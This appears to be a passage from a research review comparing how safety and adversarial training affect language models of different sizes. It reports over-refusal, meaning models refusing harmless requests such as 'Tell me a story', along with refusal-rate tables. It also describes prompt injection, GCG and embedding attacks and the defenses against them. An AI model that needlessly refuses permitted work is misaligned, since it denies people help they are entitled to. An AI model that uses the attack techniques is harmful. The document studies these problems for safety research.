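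In a side experiment closer to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and varied λ, the weight on the harmlessness ones. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. This resembles the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wu, Chen and colleagues, in which raising the robustness weight lowered clean accuracy far more in narrow networks than in wide ones. But a preference model only judges responses, so the result doesn't show that a large assistant loses less capability.

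### Adversarial training of classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did use adversarial training in the strict sense. They turned language models from two families into classifiers that pick one of two labels for a text. The Pythia classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia suits the question especially well because all its models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) of text, so differences between them come from size, not extra data.

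There were six tasks. The classifiers had to detect spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB), pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. Training went as follows:

1. Train each model in the ordinary way on 20,000 examples of one task.
2. Attack 200 training examples, using the current model as the target, and add the results to a pool. The attack appends a few tokens to the text.
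3. Train on 1,000 examples, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a gradually stronger attack. To spend similar compute on every size, run 60 rounds for the smallest model and 5 for the largest.

Adversarial training was tested on Qwen2.5 models only up to 7 billion parameters. It brought the attack success rate below 5% at every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute than smaller ones to reach the same robustness.

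Howe and colleagues focus on attack success, so they report clean accuracy after adversarial training only as curves, without a table of before-and-after accuracies at each size. They write that clean accuracy usually stayed constant or improved. When trained against GCG, their main attack, all models kept or improved their initial accuracy. When trained against a weaker attack that tries random tokens, every model stayed above 80% on all the tasks shown. The curves show no visible cost at any size, and so no trend in the cost as models grow.

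They do list clean accuracies before adversarial training for the smallest and largest models. These are the lowest values across training runs, in percent:

| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| IMDB | 86.1 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| Helpful | 60.9 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmless | 59.4 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
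| Password match | 99.5 | 99.5 | – | – |
| Word length | 87.6 | 96.0 | – | – |

The spam task is too easy to reveal much loss of capability. The larger Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smaller one but scores only 1 point higher. Adversarial training could therefore destroy as much ability as separates the two models and lower accuracy by only about 1 point, or 5 of the 500 test texts. The helpfulness task is too hard to be useful here, since both models score 60.9% and it doesn't measure the abilities that the larger one gains. The film review and word-length tasks are more informative because accuracy on them rises by 8 or 9 points with size.

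The training also differed from the image experiments in ways that could hide a cost. Each round included unaltered examples of the same task, so the models kept practicing it. A fair comparison would use a standard model given the same number of extra rounds without attacks, which might have improved more. The smallest model also saw 60,000 examples during adversarial training, while the largest saw only 5,000. Finally, people who adversarially train a chat model want to know whether it can still write, reason and program, and they can't learn that from a classifier with two possible answers.

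### Defenses against prompt injection

Before-and-after scores on general tests are available for defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material a language model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user may ask for a recipe for the dish named in a text, and the text may read "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The model should give the recipe and ignore the question.

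Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, compared two training recipes for this. The older one, SecAlign, takes ordinary instructions with their data, inserts an unrelated instruction at the end of the data, and trains the model to prefer an answer to the real request (y_w) over an answer to the inserted one (y_l). The loss for an input x is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

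where π is the model's probability of writing an answer, π_ref is the original model's probability, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (unrelated to the TRADES weight). The loss falls as the model becomes likelier than the original to write the right answer and less likely to write the wrong one. The inserted instructions are simple and don't adapt to the model being trained, so this too is a looser kind of adversarial training than the one used on images.

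Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the inserted instructions at the start of the data instead of the end, and it uses answers written by the original model as training examples, instead of answers from an older model. The table gives the points lost with each recipe by two Llama models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Negative numbers are gains. The attack in the bottom row is GCG, which succeeded on 87.0% of prompts against the original smaller model and 98.1% against the larger one:

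| Test | 8 billion, SecAlign | 8 billion, Meta-SecAlign | 70 billion, SecAlign | 70 billion, Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| AlpacaEval2 (following instructions) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
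| SEP (following instructions with data) | 7.3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| Mean of the six | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Attack success rate afterwards (%) | 28.8 | 20.7 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

With the older recipe, the larger model lost more than the smaller one on five of the six tests and the same amount on the sixth. With the newer recipe, it lost only half a point less on average. Much of that difference comes from GPQA Diamond, where the smaller model lost 3.0 points, or only six of the 198 questions.

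After either training recipe, GCG succeeded roughly twice as often against the 70-billion-parameter model as against the smaller one. The larger model may have kept more of its capability partly because the training left it less robust than the smaller one. If the two were equally robust, the larger model could well lose more capability, even with the newer recipe.

Chen and colleagues also applied Meta-SecAlign to three other models. The mean loss over the same six tests doesn't follow size:

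| Model | Parameters (billions) | Mean points lost with Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 (17 active at a time) | 1.0 |

The two Qwen models are the pair better matched in robustness, because simple injections succeeded about equally often against both after training (5.8% and 6.4% of the time on the SEP test). The larger Qwen model lost more capability, improving on no test while the smaller one improved on two. Its accuracy on the reasoning puzzles fell by only 1.5 points, but it started near the ceiling, so its error rate rose by about a quarter, from 5.7% to 7.2%. However, the two Qwen models come from different generations, as do the two smaller Llamas, and both Alibaba's Qwen team and Meta changed their training between releases, so these comparisons don't isolate the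 effect of size.

### A cost that exam questions miss

The older recipe, SecAlign, barely lowered the MMLU scores in the Llama table, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost only half a point. The same model lost far more on AgentDojo, which tests models as agents that use tools for jobs such as reading a file and adjusting a payment. It completed 59.8% of the tasks before SecAlign and 6.2% after.

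Chen and colleagues traced the collapse to SecAlign always inserting its instructions last. The model learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's real request, and often returned an empty answer. In a test with the newer training answers, the model scored 15.5% on AgentDojo when all the inserted instructions came at the end and 84.5% when half of them were moved to the start.

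That final score is higher than the original model's. The original often failed to use its tools or got stuck in loops, for reasons nobody has established, and the defense happened to remove these failures. The two Qwen models and Llama 4 Scout instead lost between 1.0 and 2.1 points on AgentDojo. As with Anthropic's alignment bonus, a rise in scores may reflect flaws in the starting model more than the effect of robustness on capability.

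The AgentDojo collapse is evidence against limited capacity as the main cause of this loss. Changing the training examples restored the ability, while the model's size stayed at 70 billion parameters.

### Safety training of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers make them by training an ordinary language model further on problems such as mathematics, which often weakens its refusal of harmful requests. Safety training can restore the refusals, but it can also damage the reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) calls this loss of capability a "safety tax" and measures it as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. The tax is simpler to measure than the accuracy cost of an image classifier because it doesn't require training a separate model for comparison.

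Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it for three reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 harmful requests, in two versions. DirectRefusal pairs every request with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain uses long chains of reasoning. The harmful score is the share of harmful test questions that the model answers harmfully:

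| Model | Harmful score before (%) | DirectRefusal: GPQA points lost | DirectRefusal: harmful score after (%) | SafeChain: GPQA points lost | SafeChain: harmful score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 60.4 | 23.2 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 50.7 | 15.2 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | 29.5 | 14.6 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 30.5 |

Even among models of the same size, the capability loss ranges from 1 to 23 points. DirectRefusal made the models much safer than SafeChain did, but it also reduced their capability much more. SafeChain left them fairly unsafe and did not make LIMO any safer. A study of how size affects the loss therefore has to compare models that end up about equally safe, just as a study of image classifiers has to match robust accuracy.

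Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, did train several sizes on the same data. Their dataset has 1,000 harmful requests, with answers in which a large reasoning model works through a written safety policy before responding. They kept only the answers that another model, GPT-4o, gave full marks. Again these are plain harmful requests, not attacks tailored to the model in training. The reasoning score is the mean accuracy on five tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge:

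| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Reasoning score before (%) | Reasoning score after (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 74.8 | 76.1 | −1.3 |

Only the largest model's average score rose, which fits the idea that larger models lose less. But among the Qwen models, the loss rises with size before it falls, and the differences are close to noise. One of the five tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each question moves the average by two-thirds of a point. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got two fewer of these right after training, which lowered its average by 1.3 points, more than its whole net loss. On MMLU-Pro, the one large test, with 12,102 questions, that model lost 1.3 points, while the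 7- and 8-billion-parameter models gained 0.5 and 0.3. This is slightly better evidence that the smallest model lost more, though the range of sizes is narrow.

The larger models were also safer before the training, when the share of safe responses rose with size from 35.8% for the smallest model to 45.4%, 55.7% and 64.5% for the next three. After the training, the three smallest all gave between 90% and 95% safe responses. A model that starts out safer needs a smaller change to reach that level, which probably does less damage to its capabilities regardless of its size.

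Huang and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model used in *STAR-1*, also with 1,000 examples and five passes over them. The model lost 15.2 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal but gained 1.3 points on average with STAR-1. The examples may not be the only reason, because the measures differ and Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high. Even so, the gap between the two results is several times larger than any difference between model sizes in the *STAR-1* experiment.

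Other work on the safety tax also focuses on methods for reducing it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including training on shorter chains of reasoning and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that safety training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 itself made distilled models of several sizes safer without making them less useful. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier methods reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

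## Do larger language models refuse fewer harmless requests after safety training?

In some model families, the larger versions refuse far fewer harmless requests after safety training, but in others they refuse as many or more. Meta found that its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model balanced safety and helpfulness better than its 8-billion-parameter one. The main experiments with adversarial training in the strict sense used models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, mostly from different families, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size.

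### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Evaluators measure over-refusal with prompts that a model should answer but may mistake for harmful ones. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 of these by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word figuratively, and others ask about weapons in a video game or private details of a fictional character. They also wrote 200 harmful prompts by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. They labelled the responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as refusing and then answering anyway.

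The refusal rate can change a lot even when the model's size stays the same. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts with Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation) and 14% without it.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of prompts:

1. Have Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
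2. Have the same model rewrite each one as five prompts that sound similar but are harmless.
3. Ask GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each rewritten prompt is safe, and keep those that at least two of them accept.

This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. They also built a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused, and a set of 600 harmful prompts. On the full set, a program counts refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". On the two smaller sets, GPT-4 judges each response.

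Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the test set. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refuses 5.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 67.2% of OR-Bench's. XSTest may now be too easy to show differences between model sizes. In *Olmo 3* (2025), seven instruction-following models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all scored between 89.9 and 93.9 out of 100 on it, which leaves larger models little room to do better.

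### Why the attack success rate has to be reported too

A model can have a low refusal rate on harmless requests because it distinguishes them from harmful ones, or because it answers everything. Mistral 7B fully complied with 98.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but it also complied with extremely harmful ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts, and it refused all but one of the harmful prompts.

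Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how often they refused harmful requests and by how often they refused harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, so most models seem to have become safer by refusing more requests of both kinds. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The two studies tested different models, which may explain why their results differ.

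Either result is a problem for comparisons based only on refusal rates. If the correlation is strong, a larger model may refuse less often only because its developer made it less cautious, much as lowering the TRADES weight raises an image classifier's clean accuracy. If there is no correlation, the refusal rate gives no information about safety.

### Llama 3 at two sizes

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta measured two rates at two model sizes. The violation rate is how often a model's response breaks a safety policy, and the false refusal rate is how often the model refuses a harmless prompt. Meta fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful conversations and two kinds of safety examples. Adversarial prompts try to get a harmful response, sometimes with a trick to get around the model's refusals. Borderline prompts, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend,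 resemble adversarial ones but deserve an answer.

Meta fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on many mixes of safety and helpfulness data, then plotted the violation rate and false refusal rate for each mix. The smaller model needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the larger one, and it was harder to keep both of its rates low at the same time. Meta therefore used different mixes for different model sizes.

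Meta's explanation is that larger models are better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. A model that mostly reacts to the word "steal" can become safer only by refusing more prompts that contain it, whereas one that recognizes the figure of speech can refuse to help with theft and still answer the question about the friend. This resembles the capacity explanation for image classifiers, in which a small network can't fit a complicated enough boundary.

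The experiment is the most direct evidence that size helps, but Meta published the results only as a plot, without listing the rates. Meta also used internal test prompts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. The experiment covered only two sizes, so it can't show whether the benefit continues beyond 70 billion parameters.

Needing more safety data can itself cause over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different numbers of safety examples, with three kinds of response to the harmful requests. The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model then answered:

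| Safety examples | Refusal statement only (%) | Explanation only (%) | Statement and explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 71 | 39 |
| 512 | 32 | 75 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 71 | 36 |

When trained with 2,048 examples of bare refusal statements, the model answered only 16% of the harmless prompts. When the examples explained the problem without a refusal statement, adding more of them had no visible downside. All these versions complied with 6% or less of the harmful requests. The developer of a small model that needs extra safety data could therefore avoid much of the over-refusal by writing training responses that explain the problem instead of just refusing.

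Meta's method, like Anthropic's, is only loosely adversarial training. People and programs wrote attacks, with some of the programs' attacks made by repeatedly altering earlier prompts, and the model then trained on the collected set. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) treats training on a fixed set of attacks as a separate approach because the attacks don't adapt to the model's current weaknesses.

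### Attacks on the model's embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues brought the image method to language models. Searching for the best attack text is slow because text changes in whole tokens, and there are too many combinations to try. But a language model first converts each token to a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker who can alter those numbers directly can use gradients, as with pixels. Their method, CAT, works like this:

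1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and the fixed safe answer y, "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Change the embeddings of the request slightly, in ten gradient steps, to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. The change δ to each token has to stay within a budget ε.
3. Adjust the model's weights to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful answer less likely under this attack. In the same step, train the model to give a helpful answer y_u to an ordinary request x_u.

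Leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss is

$$-\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u\,|\,x_u)$$

where f_θ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Without the right-hand term, a model could reduce the loss by refusing everything, which earlier researchers had seen happen. Even with it, Xhonneux and colleagues had to stop rewarding the model once the other two terms were low enough, because it otherwise stopped answering harmless requests. A variant, CAPO, drops the ordinary requests and instead penalizes the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

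They measured over-refusal with 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", and checked the responses by hand. The table gives results before and after training. MT-Bench scores chat responses out of 10, and GCG is an attack that adds an optimized string to the prompt:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Method | Harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | GCG success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
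| Gemma | 2 | CAT | 100 → 100 | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 70 → 5 |
| Gemma | 2 | CAPO | 100 → 100 | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 70 → 17.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | CAT | 97.5 → 65 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.1 → 7.4 | 25 → 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | CAPO | 97.5 → 90 | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.1 → 7.5 | 25 → 0 |
| Mistral | 7 | CAT | 100 → 100 | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.7 → 5.8 | 87.5 → 17.5 |
| Zephyr | 7 | CAT | 100 → 99 | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.3 → 5.5 | 75 → 5 |
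| Llama 2 | 7 | CAT | 97.5 → 95 | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.3 → 6.0 | 42.5 → 5 |

The paper's results table labels the Zephyr run as CAPO, but the text and the list of settings describe it as CAT. The 99% figure must be a mistake or an average, since one run on 40 requests can only give multiples of 2.5%.

These results show no trend with size. The smallest model answered every harmless request after training, and the next smallest refused the most. The three 7-billion-parameter models lost between 0.2 and 3.6 points on MMLU, a wider range than the difference between any two sizes. The models come from five different families, and the two smallest were trained against a larger attack budget than the others, so even a clear trend might not have been due to size. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to try 70-billion-parameter models.

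The 40 requests also miss some refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues asked models 5,700 MMLU questions in their chat format. None of the original models they tested refused any, but after CAT, Zephyr refused 217 and Mistral refused 20, although the two are the same size and Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral.

A version of Zephyr trained with R2D2, an older method that attacks the text itself, scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the original model, but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused the command "Tell me a story" but complied with a polite request for one. Xhonneux and colleagues attributed this to the harmful training examples, most of which were commands.

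### Attacks on the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even when its internal activations have been altered to push it toward a harmful answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) altered the activations at four layers and also attacked the embeddings. To measure over-refusal, they had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, then used a program to search the model's responses for refusal phrases.

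Llama 2 7B answered 97.6% of the harmless requests before the training and 96.2% after it. Llama 3 8B answered 100% before and 99.8% after. Llama 3's scores also fell from 63.8% to 61.3% on MMLU and from 0.839 to 0.829 on MT-Bench (scored here out of 1), while the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the side effects are small.

The two models are almost the same size, so the comparison can't test the effect of size. It also doesn't compare the families fairly, because the trainers protected each model's ordinary abilities differently. They trained Llama 2 on a set of ordinary conversations, but penalized Llama 3 for departing from its own original answers to ordinary requests, using a KL divergence like the one in TRADES. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that this penalty works better when the training conversations are worse than what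 the model could write, and they found that it helped more capable models keep their abilities. If so, training on the same conversations might hurt a large model more than a small one, and the loss of ability would appear to grow with size because of the data.

*MixAT* (2025) also applied adversarial training to larger models, including Qwen2.5 with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. On the 40-request test, the 14-billion model answered 92.5% of requests after CAT and 95.0% after latent adversarial training, but on XSTest it scored 52.4% and 78.8%. Because methods can differ by 26 points at one size, a comparison across sizes needs a single method and a demanding test.

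### Refusal rates within model families

Comparing models from one family removes some of the confounding. These are the shares of OR-Bench's hard prompts that models of disclosed size refused, as Cui and colleagues measured them:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 / 13 / 70 | 87.4 / 91.0 / 96.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8 / 70 | 69.3 / 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 / 70 / 405 | 31.0 / 3.0 / 6.0 |
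| Gemma 2 | 9 / 27 | 80.0 / 62.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 7 / 32 / 72 | 39.2 / 50.7 / 46.9 |

Refusals fell sharply with size in Llama 3, Llama 3.1 (up to 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 2, rose with size in Llama 2, and showed no consistent trend in Qwen 1.5. The results for Llama 3 and 3.1 fit Meta's own experiment. But refusals changed at least as much between generations as between sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate was 38 points lower in Llama 3.1 than in Llama 3, while going from 8 to 70 billion parameters within Llama 3 lowered the rate by 32 points.

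The choice of prompts also distorts the models' order. Cui and colleagues picked hard prompts that large or new models had refused, which makes those models look worse. On the full set of 80,000 prompts, Llama 2 70B refused slightly fewer than the two smaller versions, so its higher rate on the hard set may come from this selection. Llama 3 70B may instead look better than it should, because it helped decide which prompts were safe, and a model that has judged a prompt safe will probably answer it. Cui and colleagues argue that such bias is limited.

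OR-Bench also notes that the newer Llama models refuse fewer harmless prompts partly because they accept more harmful ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 21.3% of the benchmark's harmful prompts. The paper concludes that a larger model doesn't necessarily have a better balance between refusing harmful prompts and accepting harmless ones.

*aiXamine* (2025) reports results more favorable to larger models. It averages four over-refusal tests into a score out of 100, where a higher score means fewer needless refusals. Qwen2.5 scored 89.5 with 14 billion parameters and 83.3 with 7 billion, and Llama 3.2 scored higher with 3 billion than with 1 billion. But among two Qwen2.5 models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the 14-billion model scored lower than the 7-billion one, 79.4 to 89.9. Most of that gap comes from OR-Bench, where the larger model scored 58.0 and the smaller one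 96.6. On XSTest, the larger model scored higher.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that the number of parameters had no impact on refusal rates for politically sensitive prompts, and attributed the differences between models to developers' safety methods. The model most inclined to refuse was a Llama with 8 billion parameters, and the one most inclined to comply was an OLMo with 7 billion.

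Studies that apply one fine-tuning method to many models can still confound model size with model family. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) covers 15 models from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its largest size group contains only Llama models, but the smaller groups also include Falcon models, and the smallest includes Gemma models as well. Comparing only the paper's Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, would be fairer.

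Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused 96.2% (Haiku), 94.4% (Sonnet) and 91.0% (Opus) of OR-Bench's hard prompts, and Mistral's small, medium and large models refused 13.3%, 13.9% and 9.7%. The top model in each range refused the least, but the developers have not published the parameter counts, so even the order of sizes is a guess, as it is for many commercial models. A more expensive model may also differ from a cheaper one in its safety training.
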